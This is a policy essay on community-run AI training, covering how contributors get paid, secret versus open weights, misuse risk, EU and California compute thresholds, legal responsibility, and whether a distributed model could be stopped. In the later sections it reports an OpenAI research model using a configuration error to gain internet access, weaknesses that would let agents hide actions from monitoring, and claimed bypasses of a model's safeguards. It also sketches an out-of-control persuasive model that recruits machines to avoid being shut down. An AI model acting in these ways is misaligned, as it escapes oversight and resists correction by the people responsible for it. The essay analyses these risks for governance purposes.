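Pluralis wants to repay contributors from what users pay for the model. Suppose training costs $10 million and the network expects to sell a billion answers. It has to charge 1 cent per answer to recover the training cost, plus perhaps 0.5 cents to cover the cost of running the model. A rival with a copy has no training cost to recover and could charge 0.6 cents. The network would have to match that price, and would then recover only a tenth of what it spent on training.

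A project has to keep its weights secret only if its contributors' income must come from selling access to the model. Covenant-72B's contributors earned coins and BLOOM had public funding, so both projects could publish their weights.

### What contributors give up

Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, calls the inability to see the full weights a "single compromise" that preserves every benefit of open source. He also expects a model with this restriction to be easier to audit than one whose final weights are public. His later paper with colleagues contradicts this, acknowledging that the method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights and could help those who want to host harmful AI. The paper suggests that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results, but auditors could still test only its answers.

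In return, a community can protect its values much better than it could with open weights, as long as the network's rules require broad agreement before anyone changes the model.

If a few people control the rules of a network whose model can't be extracted, they control every copy in use. A school that uses an open model as a tutor can keep last year's version, but if the model runs only on the network, the school has to accept changes to the tutor's answers or stop using it. If Covenant AI had trained a model that couldn't be extracted on a network run like Bittensor, it would have had to leave the model behind under rules that two unnamed key holders could change.

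A network could soften this by promising to publish the weights after two years, or whenever a large majority of contributors voted for it. Either promise would reduce what contributors could expect to earn. The network could also publish a model that runs only after someone authorises its decryption, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this on the most capable models.

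### Whether community models add to the risk of misuse

In his 2024 essay *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long sets out to build an "uncensored" public model and lists removing political censorship as one use of retraining. But criminals can also retrain a model to remove its refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or motive to do so, but highly motivated people remain a concern, and they may also use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

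Defenders of community-run training can reply that a new model should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to assess such projects this way. By late 2025, companies' open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Someone planning a cyberattack would therefore gain very little from Covenant-72B, which performed about as well as a company's open model from 2023.

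*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closed models have a similar weakness if their owners let customers retrain them. In one experiment, retraining a model on ten examples through OpenAI's own service compromised it for less than $0.20. But a company can screen the examples, close the customer's account and withdraw the altered model, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the weights.

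The marginal-risk reply fails once a community model lets someone do serious harm that they could not do with any model already available to them. For example, it might guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus when no existing model could. A general test score would not reveal this. If companies removed text about dangerous viruses from their open models' training data and a pool kept it, the pool's model could be weaker overall but more dangerous in that area.

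Companies could also stop publishing new models. A pool would then have the most capable published model once it overtook the last company release, even if it remained far behind the closed models. Kryś and colleagues expect community-run training to matter more for the spread of AI capabilities if companies stop publishing.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a larger total increase. If ten projects in a row each release a model that is 10 per cent better at a dangerous task than the last, each can say it added little, but the tenth model will be about 2.6 times as good as the model that came before the first. Projects should therefore also compare their models with a fixed starting point.

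Kryś and colleagues think government intervention may be unnecessary if community models stay well behind the frontier and people can develop good enough defences. A one-year delay might be enough to fix software flaws that the leading models had found, but not to prepare for a new disease.

### What openness leaves with the large companies

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that openness alone reduces the power of large technology companies. Publishing weights does not give people the computers they need to train or run large models, and companies also control important software tools and the products through which models reach users. Openness can even help these companies, because they can easily adopt improvements made by outsiders who build on their tools.

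Community-run training addresses this only in part. It brings in computers from other owners, but Covenant-72B's participants still needed Nvidia chips, and Agora runs on PyTorch, software that Meta first developed. Community-run training also does little about distribution. Long himself argues that if models become equally good, most people will use whichever is built into the products they already have. He compares this with Standard Oil, which held a complete monopoly even after kerosene became uniform in quality and its price fell from 26 to 5 cents a gallon.

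Open weights can be valuable without ending the companies' dominance, which is the best answer to Widder, Whittaker and West. A school that dislikes its AI tutor's answers can retrain a small open model and run it on its own computers without anyone's permission. If enough schools could do this, companies would have a reason to listen to them. The argument is most convincing for models that run on an ordinary computer. To run the largest ones, a school would probably have to rent machines, often from one of the same companies. And most students will still use the tutor that comes with their school's software.

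## Whether governments can regulate or stop a community-run model

A school that runs its own copy of an open model does not depend on a company to keep its AI tutor working, but a government that wanted the model withdrawn would have to find every school with a copy. Governments have so far tried to control powerful AI mainly through large data centres and the companies that own or rent them, and a community-run model may involve neither.

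### How regulators use computing power

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators focus on computing power. Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Governments can restrict who buys advanced chips. And the number of operations used in training roughly indicates a model's abilities before anyone has tested it.

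The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model that it considers just as capable. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

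California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that use more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train a model. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

| Model | FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with California's 10²⁶ |
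|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 (a company's model) | About 6 × 10²⁶ | 60 times | 6 times |

Covenant-72B would have to be about 21 times larger to reach the EU's threshold and 210 times larger to reach California's. If the largest community runs kept growing 20-fold a year from its size in March 2026, they would get there in

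$$\frac{\ln 21}{\ln 20} \approx 1.0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ln 210}{\ln 20} \approx 1.8\ \text{years}$$

which means spring 2027 and around the end of 2027. Growth may well slow before then, and Epoch AI does not expect community runs to reach the frontier this decade. But both thresholds are now well below the frontier. On paper, a pool the size of Folding@home at its peak would pass the EU's in about 48 days.

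Models trained below a fixed threshold also become more capable each year, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP because the largest companies' training runs have grown so quickly. The higher threshold would also keep community runs below it for longer.

Regulators mostly have to trust developers' figures. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check them. In this respect, an open community run may be easier to regulate than a company's. Anybody can estimate Covenant-72B's training compute from its published size and amount of training text, whereas the figure for Grok 4 is an outsider's estimate.

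### Who is legally responsible

A threshold helps only if somebody has to obey the rules attached to it. The AI Act puts these duties on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a collaboration will usually be the provider, but the collaboration itself could be, so regulators have to decide case by case.

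When a company coordinates a training run, it is fairly clear who the provider is. Prime Intellect set the recipe for INTELLECT-1 and approved the participants, so it would likely be the provider. The owners of the machines would be much like a cloud company that rents out chips. A model of INTELLECT-1's size would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models anyway, because training it takes less than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

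In a coin-based network, more parties could count as the provider. For Covenant-72B, they include Bittensor's key holders and the contributors who supplied the chips. Covenant AI is still the most likely provider, since it chose the training text, did the post-training and published the weights.

But suppose the coin's holders had voted on the recipe and a program had published the result automatically. The Commission could try to treat the network itself as the provider, because the Act's definition covers people, companies and other bodies. The Commission would still need someone to answer its letters and pay any fine. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it is unclear whose turnover would count if the income went straight to thousands of wallets.

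If a project has no coordinator, regulators might not find a provider. A contributor who supplied a thousandth of the computing has hardly developed the model, and may have had no part in releasing it. Regulators could turn to a company that builds the model into a product, such as an AI tutor. That company would be responsible for its own product, but it might be unable to explain how the model was trained, and it could not withdraw other people's copies.

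SB 53 applies to whoever trained a model or initiated its training, which might include the person who published the software and starting weights. But its heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and a network that passes all its income to contributors might never have that much of its own.

### What the exemptions for open models cover

Many community runs would have fewer duties under the EU's AI Act because they publish their weights. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. Such providers outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must license the model so that anyone can use, change and share it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Exempt providers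 must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text.

Covenant-72B's Apache licence should meet these terms. BLOOM's licence is harder to judge because it forbids certain uses. The guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use but permit narrow restrictions on safety grounds. The kind of model Pluralis wants would not qualify, since the network would keep the weights secret and charge for access.

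The exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Above it, the provider of an open model has the same duties as any other provider, although some are hard to fulfil once the weights are public. The provider can test the model before release and report incidents afterwards, but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

People who retrain an open model usually don't take on a model provider's duties. Under the guidelines, they become the provider of the new version if retraining uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. For Covenant-72B, the limit would be $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, far more than most retraining uses. A company could therefore train the model to defend oligopolies and stay well below that limit.

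### Whether regulators could find a run

Kryś and colleagues worry that community-run training could become harder to detect and oversee as networks lose their central points of control. They also warn that spreading a training run across separate sites could weaken rules based on the total computation used.

Yet a project that recruits strangers can't be very secret. It needs a website and instructions, and many projects also publish a dashboard or a ledger. A regulator could more easily learn that a run exists than find out who owns the machines or which countries the owners live in.

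Cloud companies already record how long customers use their chips and how much power the machines draw. Ansari cites tests in which software used these records to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Researchers have not systematically tested this method against customers who try to disguise their work, and it does not cover privately owned machines.

Kryś and colleagues want faster progress on identity checks for cloud customers, monitoring, and controls built into chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in 2026, the controls would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034. They would also build government monitoring into computers that ordinary people own.

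Export controls, by contrast, can limit who takes part even if no one finds the run. Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to stay relevant because scattered training changes how people use chips, not how many they need. Covenant-72B, for example, required each participant to have at least eight B200 chips. The controls would restrict Agora less, since it accepted consumer graphics cards. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments also consider memory speed and the equipment that connects chips within one machine, since both affect how useful a chip is for large-scale training.

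### The No-Off Problem

Even if a government found a dangerous model and its owners, it might not be able to stop the model. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". He imagines a model that can influence people and is out of control, either because attempts to align it failed or because its makers intended it to be. A company could stop such a model by cutting the power to its servers, but Long argues that a network would be much harder to stop because of its structure, its payments and its openness to newcomers.

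A network has no single switch. Suppose it splits a model into $S$ parts and keeps $R$ copies of each, one per machine. If every owner independently keeps their machine running with probability $q$, the chance that at least one copy of every part survives is

$$\left(1-(1-q)^R\right)^S$$

For a model in ten parts, this gives:

| Chance that each owner leaves | Model survives, 100 machines | Model survives, 1,000 machines |
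|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 90% | 1.4% | 99.97% |
| 99% | Almost impossible | 1% |

The larger network would probably survive even if nine in ten owners left. It would last longer still if the remaining machines could take over missing parts.

Owners also have a financial reason to stay. If a model earns $100,000 a day and 1,000 machines share the money equally, each receives $100. If 900 leave and the customers remain, the other 100 receive $1,000 each. A campaign that persuades most owners to leave could therefore make staying more profitable for the rest. The model's income would probably fall as the network slowed down, but the remaining owners would be worse off only if it fell by more than 90 per cent.

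That money would also attract newcomers, and nobody can turn them away from a permissionless network. Long adds that a persuasive model could recruit more machines without being self-aware. To stop the model, the existing owners would have to leave at about the same time, and potential replacements would have to turn down the money.

Long offers only partial remedies. Outsiders could sabotage a dangerous training run by submitting bad updates, though they would lose their deposits. This works less well the better the network is at rejecting such updates, and it would not stop a finished model from answering questions. If checks became nearly perfect and required few resources, Long thinks the only remaining option might be physical, such as disrupting communication lines. That could also cut off many people who have nothing to do with the model.

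### Who could stop today's projects

Current projects still have people who could stop them. Only Pluralis ran the first and last stages of Agora's training, so it could have halted the training by switching off its own machines. On Bittensor, two of the three key holders can change the software that runs the whole network. A government that identified these people could order them to act.

Published weights alone also don't create the full No-Off Problem. Kryś and colleagues point out that serving a powerful model to many people takes specialised computers, usually in data centres, where governments can intervene. This would change if a network of strangers could run such a model for everyone. Petals, a volunteer system that Long describes, has already run a model with 70 billion weights at up to six text tokens a second, roughly reading speed. The No-Off Problem is therefore a reasonable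 concern about where these projects are heading, but none of the runs discussed so far has this problem.

A single company can stop training much faster. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

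OpenAI also has a financial reason to keep training, but only its management had to agree to the pause, and no group of owners could carry on without the rest. Management also decided when to resume. Earlier in the year, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Central control makes a quick stop possible, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds it to stop training and to keep it stopped for long enough.

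### When a government used the switch

A government can also order a company to cut off access to its models. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed for selected users. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to give access to anyone outside the United States or to foreign citizens inside it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says a US official confirmed the letter.

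The US order limiting foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To ensure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to disable them for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

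The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details. It said the only bypass it knew of essentially involved asking the model to read one particular program and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

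Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some people saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Others thought the company had invited the order by calling Mythos too dangerous for wide release.

About 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. The company said it would start restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

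These events give supporters of community-run AI a strong example. Long argued in 2024 that most users of leading models live outside the countries that regulate those models and never chose those governments. A school in Nairobi that had built its AI tutor on Fable 5 would have lost the tutor overnight because of a decision by a government that Kenyans do not elect.

But the example is a better argument for keeping a copy of a model than for pooling computers to train one. The US government could have sent the same letter to an American coordinator, and a network with a gatekeeper like Agora's Authorizer could have shut out foreign participants. A downloaded model would have protected the school whether a community, a Swiss university or a Chinese company had trained it, though it would probably have been weaker than Fable 5.

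The argument for having a switch is equally serious. If the bypass had let criminals use Mythos to attack hospitals, withdrawing the model within hours could have prevented harm. Nobody could have withdrawn weights that were already on thousands of computers. The open weights that protect a school from an unjustified order would also let an attacker keep using the model after a justified one.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A network that kept its weights secret could also divide the power to stop the model. Suppose five institutions each held a key and any three could halt it. If each had a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an unjustified order, the chance that at least three would do so is

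$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%$$

If each of the five institutions had a 90 per cent chance of acting in a real emergency, at least three would act 99.1 per cent of the time. This is safer in both situations than relying on one institution, as long as the five decide independently. Three institutions in the same country might not be independent, because they might all receive the same order. Bittensor's two-of-three rule also divides control, but its key holders are unnamed, so users can't judge how independent they are.

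### Who gains and who loses

The US government would lose the most control if ownerless networks became competitive, because it can now reach several leading developers with a letter. Smaller countries have less control to lose and might value a model that no foreign government can switch off, but they couldn't stop one that helped criminals either. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, said at a panel that "no one knows how to deal with distributed open weight models" (Broadband Breakfast, *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, 2026). Kryś and colleagues favour more research into making society resilient, which would help governments prepare for models they can't withdraw.

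Frontier developers would have to pay for testing and reporting that a pool with no identifiable provider might avoid, although today's pools are too far behind to gain much from this. But capable public models also help frontier developers by making it harder to justify restricting a company's product. Anthropic made a similar argument when it pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5.

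Users abroad would gain a model that nobody could take away, but they might have nobody to hold responsible for it. If an AI tutor on a network with no owner gave a student dangerous advice, the school might have no provider to complain to, and a regulator might have nobody to order to correct it. For now, a school can get some accountability and some protection against losing access by using a company's tutor and storing a smaller open model as a backup.
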